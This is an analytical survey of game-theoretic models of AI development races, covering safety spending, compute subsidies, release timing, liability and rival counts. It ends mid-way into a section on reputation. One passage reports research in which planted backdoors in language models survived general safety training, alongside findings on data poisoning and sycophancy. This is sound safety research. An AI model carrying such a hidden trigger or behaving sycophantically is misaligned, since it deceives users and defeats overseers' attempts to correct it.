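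Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. The race is safest when no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that can see a rival close behind knows exactly what it would gain by cutting corners. But more knowledge can also lower the risk, as the table shows when *μ* is 1, where teams that know everyone's capability run a lower risk than teams that know only their own. The harm from information also depends on each team making a single, final choice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, let two firms respond to each other over time and found that being able to watch a rival stop helps both to stop.

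The number of teams also matters less when less depends on who wins. In the original game, with *μ* at 1 and all capabilities known, five teams with an enmity of 0.1 run a 22% risk of disaster, about half the risk of two teams with an enmity of 0.5. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a pledge under which the winner gives a share of its extreme profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the teams consider that gift 20% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.5 then has the same effect as one of about 0.28, and a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.72 instead of 0.4. Bova and colleagues found that teams gain most from signing the pledge when the race is most dangerous, though it takes effect only if every team signs.

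### Racing for a prize under a shared danger

In that game only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas every developer can add to the danger in a model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. *N* identical developers each choose what share of their compute to use to make models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

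The danger grows with capability and shrinks with safety knowledge, which builds up month by month. A developer that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. With Gan's baseline numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay makes everyone safer.

Each developer wants to maximise the product of three things:

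(chance that nobody causes a catastrophe) × (discount for arriving late) × (*p* × Π + *B*)

Here Π is a commercial prize, *p* is the developer's chance of winning it, and *B* is what its business is worth without the prize. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the prize and all the businesses. Arriving earlier raises *p*, at a rate Gan calls *κ*. If *κ* is zero, chance alone decides who wins the prize, and if it is very large, the first developer to arrive wins. Gan's main case sets *κ* at 0.075 per month, so a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

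Now let all *N* developers move at the same pace, and suppose that one of them considers arriving a month later. It would lose *r*, the monthly discount rate. It would also lose some of its chance at the prize, which costs it *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* ÷ *N* of its expected payoff, where *π* is the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake, Π ÷ (Π + *NB*). Against this stands the danger avoided. Let *V* be the fall in total hazard if every developer took an extra month. One developer accounts for only one *N*th of the hazard, so its own delay removes *V* ÷ *N*. The race settles where the cost and the benefit are equal:

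*V* ÷ *N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* ÷ *N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives Gan's condition:

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Developers accept another month of delay only if it would cut the industry's hazard by more than the right-hand side. A common rule that slowed everyone equally would leave each developer's odds unchanged. Whoever set the rule would consider the whole hazard, and so would accept delay until *V* = *r*.

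With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize that makes up half of what is at stake, the threshold is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the threshold under a common rule. Discounting contributes 0.25%. The hazard externality adds 0.50%, because each developer counts only a third of the danger it causes. The contest adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. The threshold is 5.0% with two developers and 10.6% with four. It rises with each newcomer because every developer has one more rival to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the hazard.

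Gan turned these thresholds into the following scenarios.

| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three developers, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
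| Four or five developers racing | 95% (the maximum) | 15 | 81% |

The common rule in the table practically halts capability research for years. If it could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 47%.

#### What the numbers rest on

These scenarios are assumptions, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are judgements. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and chose *κ* to make the equations produce that share. The row for three racing developers is therefore an input, so the model is not evidence that developers race that fast. The other rows follow from it, and some are sensitive to *κ*. Halving *κ* lowers the risk with three racing developers from 75% to 49%.

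The assumed danger matters as much. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but the reduction is only 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance from racing is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes developers choose to spend exactly half their compute on research. Gan mentions surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10%, which would be too low for the main case. But those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable figure for this model should be higher.

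Gan also divides the 69-point gap between the contest and the hazard externality, but the split depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If the externality is removed first, by making each developer count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's average share is therefore 65%, or 44% in the 25% scenario. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger it causes will accept three times as much danger for the same improvement in its odds.

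#### One careful developer, more safety research, or open findings

A developer that slows down alone achieves fairly little in this model. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the level set by the common rule, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. If the developer instead cuts its research to 5% or 10% of compute, it achieves 28% or 30%, respectively, of the benefit of a rule that holds all three to that level.

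Forcing all three to do more safety research works better, but they offset part of the gain by doing more capability research. When Gan raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 10%, they raised their capability research from 50% to 59% of compute, and the risk fell only to 67.5%. At a safety share of 25%, they put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the risk was 54%. Adding a common rule on speed at the same safety share would bring it to 4%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it can reduce the risk but does not slow the race.

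If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest would end. The externality would also disappear. In a group of three, one developer's extra research would speed up the shared frontier by only a third as much as if all three did it, and would add a third as much danger. Each developer would therefore face the same trade-off between speed and danger as the whole industry, and would choose the common-rule pace even without a rule. Gan calls this an ideal. In practice, companies publish late and keep their most useful findings to themselves, and foreign rivals can read whatever appears. A delay of even a few months would give the publishing developer a head start and bring back part of the contest.

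### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to try

Developers must also decide when to release a finished system. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model this decision as a game between two firms over two periods. Each firm's system may have a dangerous flaw. If a firm releases its system in the first period, both firms learn whether that system is flawed. A flawed system causes harm, and the firm withdraws it. A firm that waits can test its system privately, but the test may miss the flaw. If only one firm releases early and its system proves sound, its first-mover advantage is that it keeps more than half the market after its rival enters.

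A numerical example using their formulas shows how competition can cause premature release. A firm with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a sound system, and a flawed system costs its maker 1 in liability. The chance of a flaw is 52%, and tests catch every flaw. Releasing early therefore loses 0.04 on average (0.48 − 0.52). Waiting reveals just as much as releasing early, so the two firms would be better off if both waited.

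Suppose the first mover keeps 60% of the market, 10 percentage points more than an equal share. This advantage matters only if both systems turn out to be sound. If flaws in the two systems are independent, the chance of that is 0.48 × 0.48, so the head start is worth about 0.023. That is too little to make a firm release early alone. But if its rival is also releasing early, the two share the first-period market and its losses, and each expects to lose only 0.02, so releasing early becomes the better choice. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, and both may release early for fear of losing market share, although both would do better by waiting.

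Correlated risks make this worse. If the two systems share all their flaws, the chance that both are sound rises to 48% and the head start is worth 0.048, so each firm releases early whatever it expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues consider this correlation realistic because developers use similar methods and adapt a few underlying models.

But correlation also lets a firm learn from its rival's experience, and with weaker tests this can keep both from releasing early. Suppose the chance of a flaw rises to 62%, the flaws are still fully shared, and tests catch only 72% of them. The two firms together earn 0.14 if at least one releases early, because they then learn from the market whether the technology is safe, and 0.08 if both wait. But neither releases early, because a firm that does so alone expects to lose 0.01, while the one that watches gains 0.15.

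Choi and colleagues call this outcome insufficient entry, judging it by the firms' joint profits rather than by safety. They also show that when a failure would do enough damage to society, and the two periods count equally, it is best for neither firm to release early. In that case, each firm's wish to let the other go first protects the public.

Better testing tends to weaken each firm's reason to release early, but it does not steadily reduce the danger of a race. It can make waiting the best joint choice for the two firms while each, deciding alone, still releases early, so a release that used to serve them both becomes premature. If the head start is valuable enough, even perfect tests do not stop the race, as in the example with shared flaws and a 52% risk. As the chance of a flaw rises, firms move from racing to waiting for each other, and at a high enough risk neither would release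 early even if they acted together.

#### How much a firm should pay for harm

Choi and colleagues also work out how much liability would make a firm's release decision match society's. Let *D* be the total harm from a flawed system and *L* the part that its maker pays. A sound system gives the firm a profit of 1 and its users a benefit of *C*. Society compares a gain of 1 + *C* with a loss of *D*, and the firm compares a gain of 1 with a loss of *L*. The two comparisons always agree if

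*L* = *D* ÷ (1 + *C*)

If users gain 3 for every 1 of profit the firm makes, the firm collects a quarter of the benefits, so it should pay 100 for a failure that does 400 of damage. If it had to pay the full 400, it would hold back systems worth releasing. This differs from the usual rule that whoever causes harm should pay for all of it, and it works only when the firm has enough assets to make the payment.

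The condition fully solves the problem only for a firm without rivals. With two firms, it aligns their joint interest with society's, but each still gains by moving before the other. Choi and colleagues therefore want policies that weaken the first-mover advantage or make the technology more varied. They see a case for directly regulating risky releases where those policies fall short.

### When another rival does not reduce care

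The common conclusion that more competitors make each developer less careful assumes a prize that a developer can take from its rivals by being faster or less careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, every team chooses complete safety when there is no enmity between them, however many there are. In Gan's model without a contest, adding a fourth developer raises the threshold for delay only from 0.75% to 1% a month.

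Gan's result for larger numbers also depends on how the danger grows. In the main version, the total hazard at a given pace is the same for two developers as for five, so each newcomer makes the others responsible for a smaller part of it. Gan also tried the alternative, in which each developer adds a fixed amount of danger. The part of the threshold that comes from discounting and the externality then stays at 0.75%, and the contest part changes as follows:

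| Number of developers | Contest part of the threshold (% a month) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 6.75 |

From the fourth developer on, each addition makes every developer slightly more willing to slow down. The prize does not grow with the number of competitors, so what each can expect to win shrinks compared with the business it would lose in a catastrophe. Total risk still rose with each developer Gan added, up to five, because there were more sources of danger. So each developer can take more care while overall safety falls. The game of Armstrong and colleagues produced the opposite result when teams knew only their own skill, with overall safety rising even though each team took less care.

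The effect of adding a competitor also depends on where its resources come from. In Gan's model, each developer brings a full supply of compute, so five developers have more in total than three. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, whom Gan cites, found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

Competition can also reward care directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models ordinary accidents that cost money for the company using an AI model. In its example, several travel agencies rent a chatbot from the same developer. Bad legal advice from a chatbot costs its agency money, so an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from the others. When there are two agencies and their services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), an agency gains a third more from reducing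 accidents than the whole industry does. When there are five, it gains 2.3 times as much as the industry. The agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

Even here, each agency spends less on safety as more agencies enter, because it has fewer sales to protect. The developer spends more on safety as it gains customers, because the same safety work makes the model more valuable to all of them and the developer can charge each one for that added value.

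Gan and Tsoy both assume that a firm wants to take business from its rivals, but they reach opposite conclusions because the firm does this through speed in Gan's model and through fewer accidents in Tsoy's. Tsoy left out catastrophes, and the competition in the main model is between a single developer's customers. Tsoy's result is therefore a good reason to expect competition to improve reliability, where customers notice the failures and bear the losses, but a weak reason to expect rival frontier developers to protect outsiders.

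### Counting rivals of unequal size

All these models treat competitors as much alike. Dozens of organisations develop language models, but in Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety depends only on the runner-up. The others matter only if one of them might catch up. In the model this is a matter of chance, because every team's capability is drawn at random from the same range, but in the industry it depends largely on who can pay for compute. A newcomer with little compute therefore adds less competitive pressure than a randomly drawn team would, while one with a rich parent company may add much more.

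The random draw also leaves out how a developer uses its lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can use it only for precautions, because the game ends with the first powerful AI. A real developer can use the same months to work on its next model, or save the money it would have spent on precautions for its next data centre. The model's ending also means that a careless developer that falls behind can do no harm, but several companies' frontier models are now in use at the same time, and any of them could cause an accident.

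Gan's model gives all developers the same compute, unlike in reality, but its formula for the contest can still give a rough estimate for an uneven race. When three developers are level, gaining another month of head start raises a developer's expected payoff by about 2.5%. If one is a year ahead, it has a 55% chance of winning the prize, and gaining another month raises the expected payoff by 2.1% for the leader and 2.3% for each of the others. All three therefore have slightly less reason to hurry, which fits Dafoe's point that effort matters most when rivals are level. But this calculation still assumes that a month is equally hard for every developer to gain. A developer with more compute can gain a month more easily, and it can also do more safety research without falling behind.

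Gan fixes the amount of safety research, so no developer, rich or poor, can choose it. This was partly a technical necessity, because the developers' payoffs leave out revenue from customers. If developers could choose, they would move all the compute that serves customers into safety.

Choi and colleagues model two firms that have equally good tests and face the same liability. In their model, worse tests make a firm more inclined to release early, so a firm with too little compute for thorough testing would seem more likely to rely on public use to reveal problems. They did not analyse that case, and they left how much each firm spends on safety to later research.

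## What happens to safety when one developer has more compute than its rivals?

A developer with extra compute can use it to move faster or to be more careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this choice. In the model, developers buy compute and divide it between making a system more capable and making it safe. A third party, such as a government or a cloud company, can change the price of compute for everyone or for a single developer. Because a developer that pays less buys more, the model also shows what happens when one developer has more compute than another.

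### How compute becomes performance and safety

Let *Xₚ* be the compute that a developer spends on performance and *Xₛ* the compute it spends on safety. Its performance *p* and its safety *s* are

*p* = *B* × *Xₚ*^*β*

*s* = *A* × *Xₛ*^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while *α* and *β* set how quickly the returns to compute fall off. When the exponent is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double the result. The last term is the trade-off between safety and performance. If *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves *s*. If *θ* is 0, performance has no effect on safety, and if *θ* is negative, better systems are easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues think *θ* could be low where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

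Here, a developer's safety, *s*, is its odds of not causing a disaster, so *s* = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance of being safe.

The developers compete for a prize worth 1. Each one's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so a developer twice as capable as its only rival wins two times in three. It collects the prize only if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs every developer a further amount *d*. A developer therefore wants to maximise

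(chance of no disaster) × (chance of winning) − (chance of disaster) × *d* − (compute bill)

The overall risk of disaster depends on whether every developer can cause one independently or only the winner can. Suppose one developer is 90% safe and wins 80% of the time, and the other is 60% safe and wins 20% of the time. If both can cause a disaster, the chance of avoiding one is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. If only the winner can, it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%. A careless developer that is unlikely to win therefore adds far more risk when every developer can cause a disaster.

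### Cheaper compute for everyone

When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if *θ* is larger than *α* ÷ *β*, and less likely if it is smaller. To see why, multiply both kinds of spending by *c*. The odds of safety are then multiplied by

*c*^(*α* − *θβ*)

If the exponent is negative, the extra performance undoes more safety than the extra safety work provides.

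When *α* = *β* = 0.5, the threshold for *θ* is 1. If the odds of safety start at nine to one, doubling both inputs lowers them to 6.4 to one (about 86% safe) when *θ* = 2 and raises them to 10.7 to one (about 91%) when *θ* = 0.5.

This calculation holds the spending mix fixed, but developers that can buy compute at half the price would choose a new mix, so it isn't the model's equilibrium. Solving the model for two identical developers, with independent risks and *d* = 0.1, gives about 89% at *θ* = 2. They buy more than twice as much compute for safety but only 70% more for performance, because a higher risk of disaster makes safety work more valuable. At *θ* = 0.5 the result stays at about 91%. Changing the mix reduces the effect of cheaper compute but doesn't reverse it.

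Whether cheap chips are good for safety therefore depends on how much more safety work a more capable system needs. A developer that doubles its performance compute must quadruple its safety compute to keep the odds at nine to one if *θ* is 2, but needs only 41% more if *θ* is 0.5. In general, safety compute has to grow as performance compute raised to the power *θβ* ÷ *α*, and the model's threshold is where this power equals 1.

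### Does safety work keep pace as models grow?

Jensen and colleagues had little evidence on this point beyond some early results suggesting that safety improves with compute in a regular way. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, has since measured something close to the relevant power. For each type of failure, Canale measures how fast the effort needed to bring the failure rate below a fixed target grows with the size of the model. A power of 0.6 means that a model ten times larger needs about four times the effort.

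| Failure to be corrected | Models | Power at which the effort grows |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks succeeding more than 10% of the time | Pythia text classifiers | 0.60 (95% range 0.42–0.78) |
| False answers | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | −0.05 |
| Risky dispositions that the model states | Qwen2.5, same range | 0.48 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | Qwen2.5, same range | 0.89, too uncertain to classify |

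All four powers are below 1, which supports the view that well-supplied developers have enough resources for safety. Comparing them with 1 may even be too strict, because developers who train larger models efficiently also give them more data. Training compute then grows roughly as the square of model size, so safety effort could grow faster than model size and still take a shrinking share of the budget.

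There are three reasons for caution. First, for false answers and risky dispositions, the power rose gradually towards 1 among the largest models. Second, Canale proves that if the total effort is a sum of such power laws, measurements on small models underestimate the power that applies to large ones, because the fastest-growing problem eventually takes up most of the effort. Third, a developer can only correct failures it can find.

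Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, in models of five sizes. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor when the trigger was known, but general safety training without that knowledge failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

In the earlier studies that Canale reviews, larger models were safer in some ways and less safe in others. The 72-billion-parameter version of one Qwen model that reads images made one kind of error less often than the 7-billion-parameter version (4.7% versus 27.5%), but it was more often sycophantic about images (95.3% versus 72.4%). One study found that larger models were harder for testers to provoke, and another found that they were easier to poison with bad training data. Backdoors lasted longest in the largest models.

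Size may also matter less than training method. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models that differ only in size, and separately compared models that share a base but differ in later training. Later training affected safety more than size did, although very small models seemed unable to learn complex safe behaviour at all. For one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one training method improved resistance to attacks and another severely weakened it. In the formula, a good method raises *A*, and a developer can have one without owning the most chips.

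For failures that developers already know how to find, the evidence therefore suggests that *θ* is below the threshold. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *θ* for hidden failures, which are the ones most likely to cause a catastrophe.

### More compute for one developer

Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can push the chance of a disaster arbitrarily close to zero. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can use its subsidised compute for safety rather than performance. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the rivals stay in the race while the favoured developer's AI performs better and so needs more work to keep it safe.

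The table applies their formulas to two developers with *α* = *β* = 0.5, a steep trade-off (*θ* = 2), independent risks and *d* = 0.1. Both start 90% safe, and only the price the favoured developer pays for compute changes.

| Favoured developer's compute, as a multiple of its rival's | Its chance of winning | Chance it is safe | Chance its rival is safe | Chance of no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
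| 1 | 50% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 81.0% |
| 3 | 60% | 89.1% | 89.3% | 79.6% |
| 12 | 70% | 89.4% | 89.1% | 79.7% |
| 32 | 75% | 90.3% | 89.2% | 80.5% |
| 112 | 80% | 91.6% | 89.6% | 82.1% |

A threefold compute advantage, about the gap between OpenAI and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, makes both developers slightly less safe than they would be with equal compute. The advantage has to be far larger than any in the American industry before the world is safer than it would be under equality. The losses are small, and the turning point depends on the parameter values chosen. When *θ* is low enough, even a small advantage makes the world safer.

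The prediction of near-perfect safety also depends on two assumptions. The first is that a disaster would leave the developers worse off, since otherwise a rival with no hope of winning would have no reason to put resources into safety. The second is that developers value performance only for beating rivals. Jensen and colleagues concede that their result is not strictly true if developers value more advanced AI for its own sake. Real developers do, because a better model earns more even when no rival is close.

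### Which developer should get it?

Developers also differ in how much performance they get from the same chips. Jensen and colleagues tested a case in which one developer gets twice as much performance per chip as the other and a subsidy halves the price of compute for one of them. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more productive developer is safer than subsidizing its rival whenever *θ* is above −1, which includes every case in which capability makes safety harder.

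If each developer adds its own risk, the answer depends on the trade-off *θ*. When *θ* is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, but widening the gap pushes the weaker one to cut corners, so it is better to subsidize the weaker one. When *θ* is high, both skimp on safety. Subsidizing the weaker developer then tightens the race, while subsidizing the stronger one eases the pressure on it and lets it invest more in safety. At the highest values of *θ* tested, giving no subsidy was best.

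In Jensen and colleagues' model, giving more compute to the more cautious developer is only sometimes safer than giving it to a less cautious rival. They define a cautious developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve, meaning that it assumes a low *A*. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and the rival is confident enough that safety is easy, giving the cautious developer more compute is always safer. When the two disagree only moderately, giving it to the overconfident one can be safer. When each developer adds its own risk, even a large disagreement doesn't guarantee that favoring the cautious one is safer.

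They also tried a second definition, in which the more cautious developer is the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. Under many parameter values, it was better to help the *less* cautious developer. The more cautious one will not compromise much on safety to stay competitive, with or without help, while the less cautious one has been compromising on safety to keep up, and cheaper compute relieves some of that pressure. This result assumes that both developers want the prize and value safety only because a disaster would spoil it, so it would not apply to a developer that cared about safety for its own sake.

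Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of parameters, and these claims are the ones that held in every combination. They reasonably describe them as robust observations about the model's behaviour, but they did not prove them, and exceptions may exist between the points they tested.

### Dividing a fixed supply among more firms

A subsidy adds compute to the industry, but chip factories can make only so much over a year or two, so one developer's gain is partly another's loss. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives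 sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

They also find that each firm expects to gain from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, each expects a loss but races anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

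In an example with invented numbers, success is worth 10 to the winner, every firm loses 4 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% however many firms race. With three firms, each expects to win 2 (10 × 60% ÷ 3) and lose 1.6 (4 × 40%), for a net gain of 0.4. With four, each expects to win only 1.5, for a net loss of 0.1. But a firm that drops out still expects to lose 1.6, so all four stay in.

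Staying in is better by 1.5 in this example, and would be even if the loss from a catastrophe were 400. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the timing of deployment, because the loss from ruin appears in every player's payoff and cancels out, so it deters nobody. This no longer holds if one firm's withdrawal makes the world noticeably safer. Suppose that dropping out cuts the risk from 40% to 25%. If the loss from a catastrophe is 4, the firm still races, but if it is 40, the firm expects to lose 14.5 by staying and only 10 by leaving. A developer with a large share of the world's compute is more likely to be in that position than a small one, so fear of catastrophe should restrain it more.

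In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number and more dangerous when there are more. One explanation is that firms discount the future. A firm that speeds up ends the race sooner, so it gives up the value of still being in it. Extra resources bring the end of the race closer, which makes a race with a positive value worth more today and a race with a negative value even worse. Firms therefore have more to lose by hurrying in the first case and less reason to avoid it in the second.

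This is why the three economists see a case for combining consolidation with support. Fewer firms, each with ample resources, could pursue both safety and capability, whereas restricting compute for every firm could backfire in a market that is already small. Fudenberg and Koh's model also gives some reason to favor consolidation, since rivals in it never stop developing earlier than a monopolist would.

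Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when one firm credibly commits to going slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off. A government project that put safety before speed could have a similar effect. The size of that effect is less certain, since the rivals in Gan's model slowed only partly when one developer nearly stopped.

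In an earlier model, one of the three economists, Polborn (2025), reached a different result about the number of competitors. The danger comes from having at least two, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. All players choose the same level of risk even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. If this model is the better guide, a careful leader's wealth doesn't allow it to be safer as long as a single reckless rival stays in the race.

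### When rivals cannot see the gap

A company can hide the best model it is running internally more easily than it can hide its chips. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) asked whether a race is safer when rivals know each other's strength. They started from the game of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can use its lead to take precautions, and made the winner less certain. Their decisiveness parameter, *m*, sets how reliably the better performer wins. With a lead of 0.2, the better performer wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20.

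When rivals publish their capabilities, they compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but cut safety drastically if they turn out to be level. The first effect is stronger unless a tiny advantage settles the race. In an example from *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 draft by Emery, Park and Trager, openness was more dangerous than secrecy only when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, rose above about 6. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information therefore holds mainly for very decisive races.

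The draft links decisiveness to compute. If progress comes mostly from running known methods on more chips, the firm with the most chips will probably win and *m* is high. If progress depends on finding a new idea, a firm with fewer chips may get lucky. Higher decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety is then more likely to help a firm win. Unequal compute therefore has the most effect on who wins in the same conditions that give close rivals the strongest reason to cut corners.

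Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's safety level affects the overall danger. In the fully decisive version of the game, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the runner-up chooses 0.2. If both systems contributed equally to the danger, overall safety would be 0.3 instead of 0.4, even before either player reacted. Safety then falls further because each player can rely on the other's precautions and take fewer of its own. The larger the loser's effect on safety compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race.

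### Sharing technology so that the laggard leaves

A leader could also offer its rival technology in return for leaving the race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain between two states in which the leader shares some of its older discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. They took the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear power.

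In the model, research brings steady small benefits, occasionally causes an accident that harms both sides, and may at any moment produce a transformative AI that ends the contest. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. It shares one older discovery for each new one it makes, so the gap stays constant. The laggard gets tested technology without doing the research itself, and there are fewer accidents because only one side is experimenting.

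Paying the laggard to stop racing would not work the way sharing technology does. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal, which gives the leader a reason to keep it.

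Whether the leader and the laggard can agree to a deal depends on the size of the gap between them. If the smaller benefits of research are low, a laggard that is far behind gives up, with or without a deal. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If those benefits are higher, the laggard always finds research worthwhile, and a deal may require a medium gap, which they call the Goldilocks effect. In one of their examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it might win. At a gap of two, both sides accept the deal. At three or more, the leader refuses because it expects to win without conceding anything. High stakes make a deal possible at some gaps where it would otherwise fail, because the leader has more to lose if its rival catches up. If the smaller benefits are too high, no gap allows a deal.

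AI developers earn a great deal from every small advance, which puts them closer to the cases where bargaining fails. Laggards can also get much of the leader's technology by hiring its staff or distilling its models, without promising anything in return. The bargain would be more attractive to them if the leader could offer something they can't copy, such as access to chips.

### Slack for the leader, shortcuts for the laggard

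In most of these models, a comfortable lead gives a developer room for safety, but the models differ on how the developer behind it behaves. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, compare the trailing developer to a runner near the end of a race. Runners who are level gain little from cheating if they are likely to be caught, and those far behind have given up. The dangerous runner is slightly behind and can still win, but only by cheating.

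In one model, two states learn about a technology over time, and each decides whether to deploy it now or wait until it understands the risks. The laggard waits if it could tolerate losing or if its weaker version of the technology has little chance of success. It gambles by deploying early if losing would be nearly as bad as a disaster and its version is good enough to win. In that case, the danger falls when the laggard catches up, contrary to the rule that close races are the most dangerous. A laggard that gambles can also push the leader into deploying early.

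Safer technology doesn't always help either. In one of their examples with low enmity, both sides deploy their most powerful version immediately if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. Lowering the chance from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the total risk, because it gives both sides a reason to stop waiting.

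*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also describes a situation in which the leader holds back and the laggard does not. Two states either pause or race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field), and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When they are nearly level and neither fears catastrophe enough to pause, both race. With a wider gap and a moderate fear of catastrophe, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Both pause only if the laggard also thinks a catastrophe would be worse than defeat.

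A gap is most likely to improve safety when the leader is confident of keeping it, when followers either have no realistic chance of winning or can do well without it, and when a follower's system can do little harm. Frontier developers don't fit this description well. Followers are only months behind, they can raise money quickly, and their models are in public use whether or not they win. A threefold difference in compute is enough to make a follower hurry, but it probably won't make it give up.

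Developers come closest to meeting the condition that losing is bearable. SpaceX, Google and Amazon compete with Anthropic but also supply it, so they profit from its growth. A trailing developer that earns money from the leader's success has less reason to take risks to overtake it, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable stake in each other.

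## Do customers, courts and investors reward the safer developer?

A developer that takes more care than its rivals usually moves more slowly. This can still make business sense if customers will pay more for a safer system, or if courts and investors make carelessness cost more than it saves. Economists have studied these pressures for decades in older industries, where accidents happen often enough to be counted.

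### When a good name is worth protecting

Buyers often can't judge a product until they have used it, so a seller can charge for good quality and deliver bad. Klein and Leffler (1981) argued in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that the income a seller would lose when its customers left can deter it from cheating, even if no court enforces its promises. But a firm whose price only just covers its costs has no such income to lose. At that price every seller cheats, and buyers learn to expect it. To get good quality, buyers have to pay a premium that the seller would lose by cheating.

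A simplified version of the argument gives the size of the premium. Let *m* be a seller's yearly profit from an honest product and *s* the extra it would make each year by skimping. Each year there is a probability *q* that buyers discover the skimping, and then they all leave for good. At a discount rate *r*, honest profits are worth *m* ÷ *r* in total, while skimping is worth (*m* + *s*) ÷ (*r* + *q*). Honesty pays if

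*m* > *r* × *s* ÷ *q*

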